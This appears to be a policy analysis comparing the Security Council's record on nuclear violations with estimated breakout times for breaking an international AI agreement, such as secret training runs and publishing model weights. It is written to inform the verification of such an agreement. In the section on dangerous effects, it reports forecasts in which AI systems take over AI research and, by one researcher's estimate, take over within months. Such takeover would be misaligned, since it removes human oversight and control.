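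Whether a permanent member protects the violator best explains how long the Council takes to act after a referral. Iraq had no protector, and the Council acted fastest there. Russia and China were reluctant to act against Iran in 2006, but neither used its veto, and the Council took longer than it had with Iraq. It took longest, or never acted, where one or both of them shielded the violator, as with North Korea and Syria. Such protection can begin before a case reaches the Council. In September 2005 the European governments drafted a resolution that would have referred Iran immediately, but Findlay writes that they removed the referral because Russia and China objected.

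This reasoning may be circular, since one reason for calling China a protector is that the Council was slow. North Korea's long-range missiles offer a fairer test. After a launch in November 2017, the Council adopted new sanctions within 23 days and promised in the same resolution to restrict North Korea's oil imports further if there were another such launch. In 2022 North Korea tested the same class of missile, in breach of the same resolutions, and China and Russia vetoed the response despite that promise.

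Relations among the permanent members had changed in between. Russia had invaded Ukraine a month before the 2022 test, and American relations with China had worsened. Mutalov also points to North Korea's arms supplies to Russia, but these better explain the 2024 veto, because they had not begun by May 2022.

Fear that a resolution would be used to justify war has usually changed its wording more than its timing. Mutalov explains that Russia and China had the reference to Chapter VII removed from Resolution 1695 in July 2006 because they thought the United States might treat it as permission to act alone. The Council still adopted the resolution ten days after the missile launches. Since then, sponsors have commonly cited Article 41 to rule out the use of force. The same fear caused a longer delay in 2002, when France and Russia wanted to be sure that Resolution 1441 on Iraq would not automatically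 authorise an invasion. The Council adopted it 57 days after President George W. Bush asked for action. The United States and Britain invaded four months later anyway, which gave other governments good reason to be suspicious of later drafts.

Nearly all the quick responses followed something sudden and public, such as an invasion, a massacre or a nuclear explosion. Ministers have to comment on such an event within hours, and a delay of weeks becomes embarrassing. A hidden enrichment plant doesn't create the same pressure, so there is always a case for waiting until the next report. Even after a sudden, public event, disagreement among the permanent members can delay or block action. After the World Health Organization declared COVID-19 a pandemic, the Council took 112 days to adopt its first resolution on the disease, largely because the United States and China could not agree on whether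 to mention the organisation. In 2017 Russia vetoed the response to the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun, although the attack was as public as the one on Ghouta.

Two of these explanations together fit the record better than any one alone. A public shock can bring a case to a vote quickly, but whether the vote succeeds depends on the permanent members' interests. Those interests include what the members would lose under the proposed measure, as the slow negotiations of 2016 suggest.

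### If the violator has a veto

This conclusion rests on very few cases. Fry (2008), in *Dionysian Disarmament*, cautioned that the Council had imposed disarmament duties too rarely for anyone to be sure of a pattern, and the few cases since then add little certainty. The causes also overlap, because the states with powerful protectors were often the ones negotiating.

A more serious limit is that every state in the table had joined the NPT as a country without nuclear weapons, and none was a permanent member of the Council. This is partly because the NPT recognises the five permanent members as nuclear powers and does not require them to accept the full safeguards it imposes on everyone else, so the Agency could hardly have brought a similar case against one of them.

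Two cases outside the nuclear field suggest what would happen. In March 2018 Britain accused Russia of using a banned nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. The Council met ten days after the attack and took no decision. When Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the Council voted on a resolution the next day, as fast as it had acted when Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, but Russia vetoed the resolution.

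The leading developers of frontier AI are in the United States and China. An agreement that exempted those two countries, as the NPT's safeguards rules largely exempt the nuclear powers, would leave out most of what it was meant to control. If it included them, the two states most able to break it could each veto any sanctions. If either one did break it, the Council would probably adopt no binding measure, so the response times in the table would not apply.

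A breach by a third country would be more like the North Korean case, and the outcome would again depend on whether Washington and Beijing could agree on a text. Between 2006 and 2017 they agreed repeatedly, despite their rivalry, because neither wanted North Korea to have nuclear weapons. They might feel the same about another country having a forbidden AI system. But the obvious sanctions would cut off chips and computing services, and American or Chinese companies would lose the sales. If the offender were also an ally of one of them, the negotiation could easily last as long as those of 2016.

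A breach of an AI agreement would probably be hard to detect. It would be more like Iran's enrichment than a nuclear test, because seismometers can't detect a secret training run and the first evidence might be a disputed estimate of what a data centre was doing. If the developer published the model, or the system caused obvious damage abroad, the Council might respond within days, as it did in September 2001, but the violator would already have the system.

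## How quickly could a state break an AI agreement and get what it forbids?

A state could need anywhere from half an hour to more than two years to break an AI agreement and get what it forbids, depending mostly on what the state already has. A state without a large data centre must first build one, which takes about two years at the largest scale. A state with enough chips could train a forbidden model in a few days to several months. A state that already holds a finished model could copy or publish it within an hour.

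These figures are less certain than the nuclear ones because nobody knows how much computing it takes to train a dangerous AI system, whereas physicists know roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb needs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives this uncertainty as a reason for a low limit of 10^24 operations, the additions and multiplications a computer performs during training. Most examples below use 10^26, a hundred times as many.

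| Violation | Breakout time | Last moment to stop it | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building and equipping an undeclared data centre | About 2 years at the largest scale, probably less for smaller sites | Before training starts, and most easily before the chips arrive | Yes, by removing the chips or monitoring them |
| Forbidden training run in an existing data centre | 29 days with 100,000 chips, 289 days with 10,000 | Before the run ends, by cutting the power | Only if the state gives up or deletes every saved copy |
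| Further training of an existing model | Hours to weeks | Before the training ends | Only in part, because the state keeps the original model |
| Copying or publishing a finished model | Minutes to hours | Before the weights leave the data centre | No, once others have them |

### Building a new data centre

A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about 2.1 years to build, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI, updated in November 2026. A gigawatt can power roughly a million American homes. The largest known AI site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has computing capacity equivalent to about 1.5 million Nvidia H100s, an AI chip that researchers often use as a unit of computing capacity.

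A violator could manage with much less than a gigawatt. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates ten megawatts with roughly 10,000 H100s, so a site for 100,000 would need about 100 megawatts. Builders could probably finish it well before the 2.1 years were up.

Chips are the easiest part of such a project for other governments to block. Koopmanschap and Barten write that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, only three firms make the fast memory they need, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. They expect that governments could, as a last resort, halt the production of new chips. That would not stop a state that already has enough of them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, and 100,000 is about half a percent of that.

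Of the four violations, this one is the easiest to reverse. Like Iran's unfinished enrichment plant in 2002, a data centre that has not started training has produced nothing dangerous, and inspectors could monitor its chips or have them removed. But governments would need to act during construction, because a finished site with the capacity of a million H100s could perform 10^26 operations in about three days. Nearly all of the breakout time would have passed before the building was ready. The dispute over Iran about whether an unfinished plant is already a breach would therefore matter more with AI. An agreement could avoid it by requiring states to declare large data centres before they start building.

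### Training a forbidden model in an existing data centre

For a state that already has a data centre, the breakout time is mainly the length of the training run, which follows from a simple formula:

training time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that the run achieves. An H100 can in theory perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training. At 40 percent utilisation, it performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, and 10,000 such chips perform 4 × 10^18. They need 25 million seconds, or about 289 days, to reach 10^26 operations. With ten times as many chips, the run takes about 29 days.

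The table applies the same assumptions to three sizes of training run. The smallest is the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. The largest is Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the biggest run in its published figures.

| Total operations | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 1.5 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2.9 days | 7 hours | 28 minutes |
| 10^26 | 289 days | 29 days | 46 hours |
| 5 × 10^26 | 4 years | 145 days | 10 days |

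Scher and colleagues would allow at most 16 H100 chips outside monitored sites, and that many would need about five years to reach even 10^24 FLOP.

The shortest times in the table are theoretical minimums. They assume that every chip in the world's largest data centre works on a single run and that utilisation stays at 40 percent, which is hard to achieve with so many chips. Hardware failures also interrupt training. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) cites the logbook of an early language model at Meta, whose engineers could not keep a cluster of 128 machines training for more than a day or two without a failure. The table also excludes preparation, such as collecting data and testing the method on small models, but a state could do most of that legally if the agreement restricted only large runs.

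Better algorithms shorten a training run, because developers need fewer operations each year to reach the same level of performance. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of this effect. In two of them, the required computing halves about every eight months, or falls about threefold a year. In the third, it falls fourfold a year. At the threefold rate, a model that takes 10,000 chips 289 days to train today would take them 96 days if training started a year from now, and 32 days if it started in two years. If an agreement limited training but not research, its breakout time would therefore shrink every year unless its members kept lowering the limit.

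Stopping a run is technically easy for whoever controls the building. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that once chips are together in one monitored facility, its operator can cut power to all of them from a single point. But if the state itself is the violator, the operator will probably obey the state rather than the inspectors.

Cutting the power also leaves the completed training intact. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, and Sevilla and colleagues note that developers could pause a run and resume it on different hardware. If inspectors halted a 29-day run on day 28, the state would still have a nearly finished model, which a similar data centre could complete in a day. Inspectors would need to secure the saved copies as well as the chips, or the copies could go missing, as Iran's enriched uranium did after the attacks of 2025.

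### How long is a run worth continuing?

A state with few chips could compensate by training for longer. Sevilla and colleagues argue that this has an economic limit, because a developer that starts later can use better technology and may overtake one that started earlier.

In their basic model, a developer has a fixed budget and a deadline. If the developer waits, it can buy better chips for the same money but has less time to use them. Suppose the computing power a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate of *g* a year. Waiting then raises the run's speed at a rate of *g* a year and shortens the run at a rate of one divided by the years left. The best time to start is when these rates are equal, with 1/*g* years left. A run longer than that would do less total computation than one that started later.

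The same reasoning applies to better algorithms and larger budgets. Because the three improvements multiply one another, their rates add up:

longest worthwhile run = 1 ÷ (rate for hardware + rate for algorithms + rate for spending)

Each rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. If the growth factors are 1.37 for hardware, 3 for algorithms and 3.5 for spending, the rates are 0.31, 1.10 and 1.25. They add up to 2.67, so the limit is 0.375 years, or about four and a half months.

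Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard has a slightly higher figure for hardware, with chip performance per dollar growing by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. Training costs are still growing by a factor of 3.5 a year. The table combines these figures with Epoch AI's central estimate that algorithms improve threefold each year, and compares them with some possible effects of a pause.

| Case | Hardware | Algorithms | Spending | Longest worthwhile run |
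|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rates used by Sevilla and colleagues in 2022 | 1.32 | 1.72 | 2.80 | 6.5 months |
| Example above | 1.37 | 3 | 3.5 | 4.5 months |
| Current rates | 1.49 | 3 | 3.5 | 4.4 months |
| Current rates without spending | 1.49 | 3 | – | 8.0 months |
| Pause that stops spending growth and slows algorithms | 1.49 | 1.5 | 1 | 15 months |
| Pause that stops spending growth and progress in algorithms | 1.49 | 1 | 1 | 30 months |
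| Pause that also stops hardware progress | 1 | 1 | 1 | No limit |

The figure of 4.4 months is probably too low for today's developers. It is based on the assumption that a growing budget is a reason to wait, but Epoch AI thinks developers can now add newly bought chips to a run already under way. Epoch AI's estimate therefore leaves out spending and, with a slightly older hardware rate, comes to 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added a version of their model in which developers can add chips during a run but cannot change the algorithms. With current rates, its equation gives a limit of about six months.

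Actual training times also suggest that the limit is above 4.4 months. Epoch AI found that training times for frontier language models have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and projected that they would reach the limit of 8.6 months around May 2027. If that trend has held, a typical frontier run now lasts about seven and a half months.

The limit on training time applies only while developers are racing, so an agreement that stopped the race would remove it. Sevilla and colleagues expect developers that train for too long to be "outclassed" by their competitors, but a violator whose competitors have all stopped can take its time. With 10,000 chips, a run of 10^26 operations takes nine and a half months. That makes little sense at today's pace of progress, but it could be well worth the wait during an effective pause, since nobody else would have a better model by the end.

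A violator willing to accept a slower run would need fewer chips, so more states could break the agreement, and inspectors would have to watch data centres that no leading developer would use for such a run today. But a slower run also gives inspectors more time to find it. If they obtained evidence 60 days after the run began, a run on 100,000 chips would have ended a month earlier, while one on 10,000 chips would have 229 days left.

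### Training an existing model further

A state does not always have to train a model from scratch. Developers usually pre-train a model on a very large body of text and other data, then post-train it to improve its performance on particular kinds of work. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) focus on limits on pre-training, but caution that governments may later have to cover post-training and inference (running a finished model).

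Recent progress supports that caution. Much of it has come from reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) credits the method with the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The first "reasoning" models, which rely heavily on this method, appeared in September 2024. Since then, the best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year, while models without such training have improved by six.

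The breakout time depends on how much further training the violator needs. If the violator needs 10^25 more operations, a tenth of the large run above, the training would take 29 days with 10,000 chips and less than three days with 100,000. The breakout time could be shorter still if the agreement limited the total operations used to train a model. A state could legally train a model to 95 percent of a 10^26 limit and pause. With 100,000 chips, it could then do the remaining five percent in about 35 hours.

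Uranium enrichment creates a similar problem. By the time uranium is enriched to 60 percent, the level Iran had reached, most of the work of making it weapons-grade is done. An AI agreement could therefore place models just below the limit under closer supervision, much as the Agency pays special attention to highly enriched uranium.

Inspectors could stop further training like any other run, by cutting the power, but the training would be harder to undo. Even if the state deleted the forbidden version, it would keep the original, legal model and could repeat the training whenever it had the chips. A model can also perform better by doing more computation on each question. If the agreement defined the violation by what a system can do, a state might therefore reach the forbidden capability without further training.

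### Copying or publishing a finished model

A finished model is a set of files. Scher and colleagues describe models with hundreds of billions to trillions of weights. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Copying it takes about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, or about four and a half hours at 1 gigabit per second.

How far a release can be undone depends on its form. If a developer offers a forbidden model through its own website and keeps the weights, it can shut the service down, although users may already have caused harm with the model. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can download them. A government could order the original page removed, but it could not recall copies in other countries. If another government has a private copy, inspectors might not know how many more copies exist.

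Publication is easy to detect, but that helps very little, because the remaining time would already be zero or close to it.

This violation can practically be stopped only before the weights leave the data centre. Scher and Thiergart consider two measures promising: strong security to keep the weights there and close monitoring of the building. These protect against theft and unauthorised release, but much less against a government that controls the building and decides to publish. A published model still needs chips to run, so controls on chips could limit how widely a state used a very large model, even after it had the weights.

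### How fast are capabilities improving?

The times above measure how long a state needs to carry out a given amount of training, but not what capabilities it would gain. The best-known measure of progress in capabilities is the "time horizon" from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

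Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours. If the pace continues, horizons will grow about tenfold in a year.

The time horizon in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an AI works on it, so it is not a breakout time. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A longer horizon also doesn't show how many chips or days went into training the model.

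The doubling time matters more for an agreement that limits capabilities directly. Suppose governments banned models with a time horizon above 100 hours. At the present pace, the best public models would pass that limit in about seven months through ordinary development, so the agreement would need to enter into force before then. Once it was in force, the present pace would probably be a poor guide to a violator's progress, because it comes from an industry in which many companies compete and spending grows every year, while a violator would have only its own chips and researchers.

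The trend seems fairly solid. When ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for errors in the human completion times, the doubling time changed by less than ten percent in every version. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too long or too short, which corresponds to about four months of progress. METR may also have used more skilled people on the harder tasks, an untested bias that could change the doubling time too.

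A bigger problem is that most real work is messier than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and mostly answers that a computer can check. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's measurements with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. At METR's doubling time, horizons take about 18 months to grow 33-fold. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolated, so the gap may be widening.

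METR found a similar weakness in tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful. A forbidden model might therefore be unable to take over a violator's research, at least at first.

### How soon would dangerous effects follow?

Whether a response after breakout would still be useful depends on how soon the forbidden system could do serious damage. Forecasters disagree sharply about that timing, and much of their disagreement concerns "takeoff", the period between AI that roughly matches human abilities and AI that far exceeds them.

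The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects a fast takeoff. In its scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), AI systems take over AI research and speed up their own improvement. In its latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the group forecasts that an AI researcher better than the best human teams will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. If one arrived that year and the takeoff then lasted 18 months, superintelligence would arrive between the middle of 2028 and the middle of 2029. Scher and colleagues allow for a wider range, from months to a few years.

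Lifland and colleagues base the new forecast on METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times, and it guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland's group calculates that this puts the speed-up from AI five months ahead of its 2025 scenario. Outsiders cannot check much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, though much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

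Some forecasts are even shorter. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. The article also has a section on the many sceptics.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think that people and organisations will determine how fast society changes. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years unless governments and companies found better ways to test drugs. They take seriously the possibility that AI could automate AI research, but they see a growing gap between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. In their early tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote.

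The two groups are partly talking about different things, so both could be right for a while. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who worry less about AI expect human-level systems soon but think those systems will take a long time to transform the physical world. The AI Futures Project's forecast is about research inside a few companies, where progress depends less on hospitals, regulators or customers.

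How quickly a violator could advance may depend largely on its supply of chips. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separates the question of how soon AI will automate AI research from whether progress will then keep accelerating with a fixed amount of computing. He became much more confident that automation is near, but only moderately more confident that progress would accelerate until it produced superintelligence. The speed-up at Anthropic shows that extra research labour can roughly double the pace of progress before a shortage of computing limits it, and Davidson thinks the shortage could still do so later. A state under an AI agreement would have a fixed amount of computing if other governments had cut off its supply of new chips.

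If Kapoor and colleagues are right, a response after breakout could still do a lot of good. The violator would need months or years to spread the system through its economy and armed forces, and other governments could use that time to cut off its supply of chips and strengthen their own defences. This delay would offer less protection against harms that need little organisational change. A government that wanted a forbidden model for cyberattacks might only have to give it to one agency that already carries them out.

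If the AI Futures Project is right, the violator's system could keep improving after the training run ended, and sanctions designed for the original model might soon be out of date. Governments would then have to stop the violation before breakout or very soon after it. They cannot know in advance which forecast is correct. Preparing for a fast takeoff that never comes would waste money and effort, but assuming a slow one could leave them no time to respond.

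## How do past response times compare with AI breakout times?

At its fastest, the Security Council could act in time against a state that was building an undeclared AI data centre or training a model slowly on few chips. Even at that speed, it would be too late to stop a training run on 100,000 chips, further training of an existing model or the publication of a finished model. If the Council took as long as it did to impose its first sanctions on North Korea, it would be too late in all five cases.

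### How nuclear inspectors set their deadlines

Inspectors cannot watch all nuclear material all the time, so the IAEA decides how often to check each kind by estimating how fast a state could turn it into the metal parts of a bomb. It calls this the conversion time. The IAEA is deliberately pessimistic and assumes that the state already has the factories, has practised with substitute materials and has finished the non-nuclear parts. Its estimates leave out the time for transport and final assembly.

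The table combines conversion times from the 2022 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary with the 2001 edition's goals for detecting a diversion.

| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as a pure compound | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
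| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

For most materials, the detection goal roughly equals the slowest conversion time, and for metal it is much longer. A state that diverted plutonium metal the day after an inspection could finish the weapon parts about three weeks before inspectors were due to detect the diversion. If inspectors only just met these goals, the Board and the Council would have no time to act. The Agency instead expects the risk of early detection to deter most governments.

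The 2015 agreement with Iran added time for a response. It capped Iran's enrichment capacity and limited its stock of enriched uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin, to 300 kilograms at 3.67 percent enrichment. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), for at least ten years Iran would have needed at least one year to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb at its declared plants. A year is about twice the 177 days that passed in 2006 between Iran's referral to the Security Council and the Council's first binding resolution, but far less than the 41 months between the first evidence and that resolution.

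By March 2022 Iran's breakout time had fallen to as little as one week, according to a State Department official. In May 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency's *2025 DIA Statement for the Record* (2025) put it at "probably less than one week". The following month the American general Michael Kurilla testified that Iran could make enough material for one simple weapon in a week and for ten in three weeks, CBS News reported.

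These estimates covered only declared plants, although the American government had thought Iran more likely to use secret ones. They also left out the time Iran would have needed to build the weapon itself. A State Department official told the Congressional Research Service in April 2022 that building it would take about a year, while General Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, said "several months" in 2023. Governments might therefore have had some time to respond even after Iran had the uranium. They may not have that time with a forbidden AI model, because it is ready to run when training ends.

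### Why the time to respond could shrink during a pause

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Texas A&M University economist Gan argues that the time to respond to an AI violation could shrink even while every party keeps its promises. Gan models an agreement to pause frontier development between two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. The danger is that the follower secretly resumes work and overtakes the leader while the leader is still paused.

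The follower makes progress through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of ideas and methods from the leader. Each month diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap, so it helps most when the gap is wide. If progress from the follower's own research is constant, the time it needs to draw level with a halted leader is:

catch-up time = ln(1 + diffusion ÷ own research) ÷ share of the gap closed by diffusion each month

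Suppose the gap is 29.4 units, and the follower gains one unit a month from its own research and 3.9 from diffusion at first. At 4.9 units a month, that gap is a six-month lead. Diffusion initially closes 3.9 ÷ 29.4, or 13.3 percent, of the gap each month, so the formula gives ln(4.9) ÷ 0.133, or about 12 months. Catching up takes twice as long as the original lead because diffusion fades as the gap closes, leaving the follower with only its own research.

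If the follower cheats, the leader stays ahead only if:

detection delay + implementation delay < catch-up time

The implementation delay is the time the leader needs to restart its development after the alarm. The leader is also safe if the agreed pause ends before the follower catches up, because the leader then restarts on schedule. Gan's "response window" is the catch-up time minus the implementation delay. Unlike the remaining time, it includes the detection delay.

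At the start of the pause, a follower that cheats needs 12 months to catch up with the leader. This falls to 8.61 months after one year of the pause and 5.74 after two. Neither country has advanced in the meantime, but both have kept adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so a secret programme that starts later has more of it and closes the same gap sooner. This makes a fixed inspection standard unreliable. If the follower starts cheating at month 12 and inspectors find out ten months later, they have met a standard of detection within one year, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month earlier.

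The closer the two countries are in computing power and capability, the less time there is to respond to a violation. A follower that has as much computing power as the leader but is six months behind in capability needs 4.4 months to catch up if it cheats at the start of the pause, and 1.2 months if it cheats two years later. If the two countries have equal capabilities, the first to cheat moves ahead at once.

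In Gan's model, the leading country responds to a violation by restarting development. It can do this without anyone's approval, whereas a permanent member could veto action by the Council. Restarting is also dangerous. In Gan's main scenario, a race between the two countries has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, compared with 2.3 percent if both complete a three-year pause. At those odds, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than restart, and its threat to restart becomes credible only after about six months of safety research. Stopping the violator would be much better than reviving the race, if the Council could do so in time.

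We can test this by replacing the implementation delay with the Council's past delays. The next table shows how late evidence could emerge, in months after the cheating began, and still leave the Council enough time to act. The 177-day delay is the time between Iran's referral and Resolution 1696, and the other delays are explained below.

| Council's delay | Start of pause (catch-up 12 months) | After one year (8.61) | After two years (5.74) | Rival with equal compute, at the start (4.4) |
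|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 days | 11.1 | 7.7 | 4.8 | 3.5 |
| 40 days | 10.7 | 7.3 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| 177 days | 6.2 | 2.8 | Too late | Too late |
| 15 months | Too late | Too late | Too late | Too late |
| 44 months | Too late | Too late | Too late | Too late |
| No response | Too late | Too late | Too late | Too late |

A slow response could also end the agreement earlier. In the model, a shorter response window requires more monitoring, which each government accepts only while it is better off cooperating than racing. In Gan's example, the window must be at least 6.89 months, so the agreement remains viable until month 18.9. An implementation delay of one month, roughly what the Council needed for Iraq, brings that date forward to month 14.8, and a delay of two months to month 10.9. With a delay of 177 days (5.8 months), the two governments would never sign, because the delay and the 6.89-month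 window add up to more than 12 months.

All these figures depend on assumptions. The six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project, in whose "Plan A" scenario the United States and China pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. Gan chose the costs and benefits for illustration and writes that the numbers "are not estimates of national capabilities or catastrophe risk". Another assumption in the model is that being overtaken is decisive. However, a follower that cheated from the first day of a three-year pause would pass the halted leader, but the leader would still be first to reach AI that surpasses top human experts, about four months after restarting. The shorter deadline therefore matters most if a temporary lead is dangerous in itself, for instance because the follower could use it to attack.

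The direction of change is more reliable than the dates. When Gan doubles the assumed length of an unrestricted takeoff to three years, the catch-up time after two years of pause rises only from 5.74 to 5.80 months. An agreement that also froze the number of chips would stop the decline in catch-up time in this model, but better algorithms could still shorten it.

### The Council's record against four AI violations

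Gan's catch-up time applies to a race between two countries. A government that wants to stop anyone from building a forbidden model, regardless of who is ahead, has to compare the Council's delays with the breakout time for each kind of violation.

The comparison below uses five past outcomes:

- 28 days from Iraq's referral to Resolution 707 in 1991
- 40 days from the finding on North Korea to Resolution 825 in 1993, which was not binding
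- 455 days, or 15 months, from the finding on Iran in 2005 to the first sanctions
- 1,340 days, or 44 months, from North Korea's referral in 2003 to the first sanctions
- no response, as with Syria's reactor

It also assumes that governments obtain evidence 30 days after the violation begins, the IAEA's shortest detection goal. The breakout times are the earlier estimates for a gigawatt data centre, a run of 10^26 operations, further training of 10^25 operations on 100,000 chips, and a model that takes less than a day to copy. A plus sign means the Council acts that many days before the breakout is complete, and a minus sign means it acts that many days after.

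| Violation | Breakout time (days) | Remaining time (days) | 28 days | 40 days | 455 days | 1,340 days | No response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building a data centre | 767 | 737 | +709 | +697 | +282 | −603 | Never |
| Training run, 10,000 chips | 289 | 259 | +231 | +219 | −196 | −1,081 | Never |
| Training run, 100,000 chips | 29 | −1 | −29 | −41 | −456 | −1,341 | Never |
| Further training | 3 | −27 | −55 | −67 | −482 | −1,367 | Never |
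| Copying or publishing | Under 1 | −30 | −58 | −70 | −485 | −1,370 | Never |

The Council's speed decides the outcome only in the first two rows, because in the last three the violator has what it wants before anyone has evidence. With a delay as long as the Iranian one, the Council could act before a data centre was finished, but not before a slow training run ended.

This comparison favours the Council because it counts from the finding or the referral, which leaves out the time the treaty body took to judge the evidence. If the count starts from the evidence, the delay for Iraq is 48 days, and the Council would still act before either of the slower violations was complete. The delay for North Korea in 1993 rises to about 310 days, so a slow training run would end some 50 days before the resolution. The delay for Iran rises to about 1,400 days, so the data centre would be complete almost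 two years before the sanctions.

The results depend on when the evidence arrives. If governments took a year to discover the data centre, the Council would have 402 days left to act. That would be enough if it moved as quickly as it did on Iraq, but it would be 53 days late if it moved as slowly as it did on Iran. If the Council took 28 days to act, evidence of the slow training run could arrive as late as day 261 and still leave enough time.

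The 100,000-chip run is different because it would last only about 29 days. If governments knew of it from the start, a 28-day response would come about a day before it ended. The Council has acted faster, imposing sanctions five days after North Korea's first nuclear test. At that speed, it could vote before the run ended if the evidence arrived within the first 24 days. But North Korea's test was public, while the evidence of a training run might be disputed.

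Other states are most likely to learn of a breakout immediately when a state leaves an agreement openly, as North Korea left the NPT in 2003. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by one of the scenario's writers, calls an open breakdown a bigger and more underrated risk than a secret project. There is then no detection delay, but a state with enough chips could still finish its run before a typical Council negotiation ended. It could also prepare everything lawfully and announce its withdrawal on the day the run began.

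### Could early signs start the clock sooner?

A violator needs a building, electricity and chips before it can train anything, and each of these can give it away. If governments treated such signs as evidence, they could alert the Council before the training run started. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists several sources of these signs. Data centres contain many specialised components besides chips, so the component suppliers' records could reveal a secret site. News reports, social media posts and satellite images, including infrared ones, could also point inspectors to it.

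Even an undersea site would be easiest to find during construction. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that such a site could in principle train models with the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips, although underwater repairs would be extremely difficult. Supply-chain checks and satellite images would probably be good at revealing its construction. Once the site was running, inspectors could detect its heat only in very shallow or calm water, so they might need underwater microphones.

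Early signs are therefore a good reason to measure the response time from construction, the stage at which the Council already has the most time. They help less against a state that already has chips and a building. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret government AI facilities probably did not exist, but warned that this could change as governments recognised what was at stake. A state could also use a declared data centre for a forbidden run. Inspectors and instruments on the site might detect the run within hours, but even with almost no detection delay, the Council would barely have enough time to respond to the 100,000-chip run.

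The slow training run, which the Council has the best chance of stopping, may also be the hardest to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find data centres above about ten megawatts and may miss smaller ones. A run on 10,000 chips gives the Council many months to act, but its site would use about ten megawatts, which is at the edge of what satellites can identify. The 30-day assumption is therefore optimistic for such a run. Scher and Thiergart suggest also monitoring power grids and using informants. They point out, however, that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts, so a state might generate the power covertly.

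Smaller sites will become more useful to a violator. By Scher and Thiergart's figures, chips do about 1.6 times as much computing per watt each year. If better algorithms also keep cutting the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year, the electricity required falls by a factor of 4.8 each year. A run that needs 100 megawatts today would need only 10 in about a year and a half. A ban on research or on new chips would slow this, but without one, the violations that leave the Council the most time to act would gradually stop showing up in satellite images.

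Estimates of how much computing could stay hidden are uncertain. *Introducing Plan A* gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips, mostly because they are in huge data centres and the makers have customer records. The remaining 1.5 percent of today's 20.2 million would be about 300,000 chips. If one state gathered them in one place, it could complete a run of 10^26 operations in roughly ten days, at the utilisation assumed earlier. In practice they would probably be scattered among many owners.

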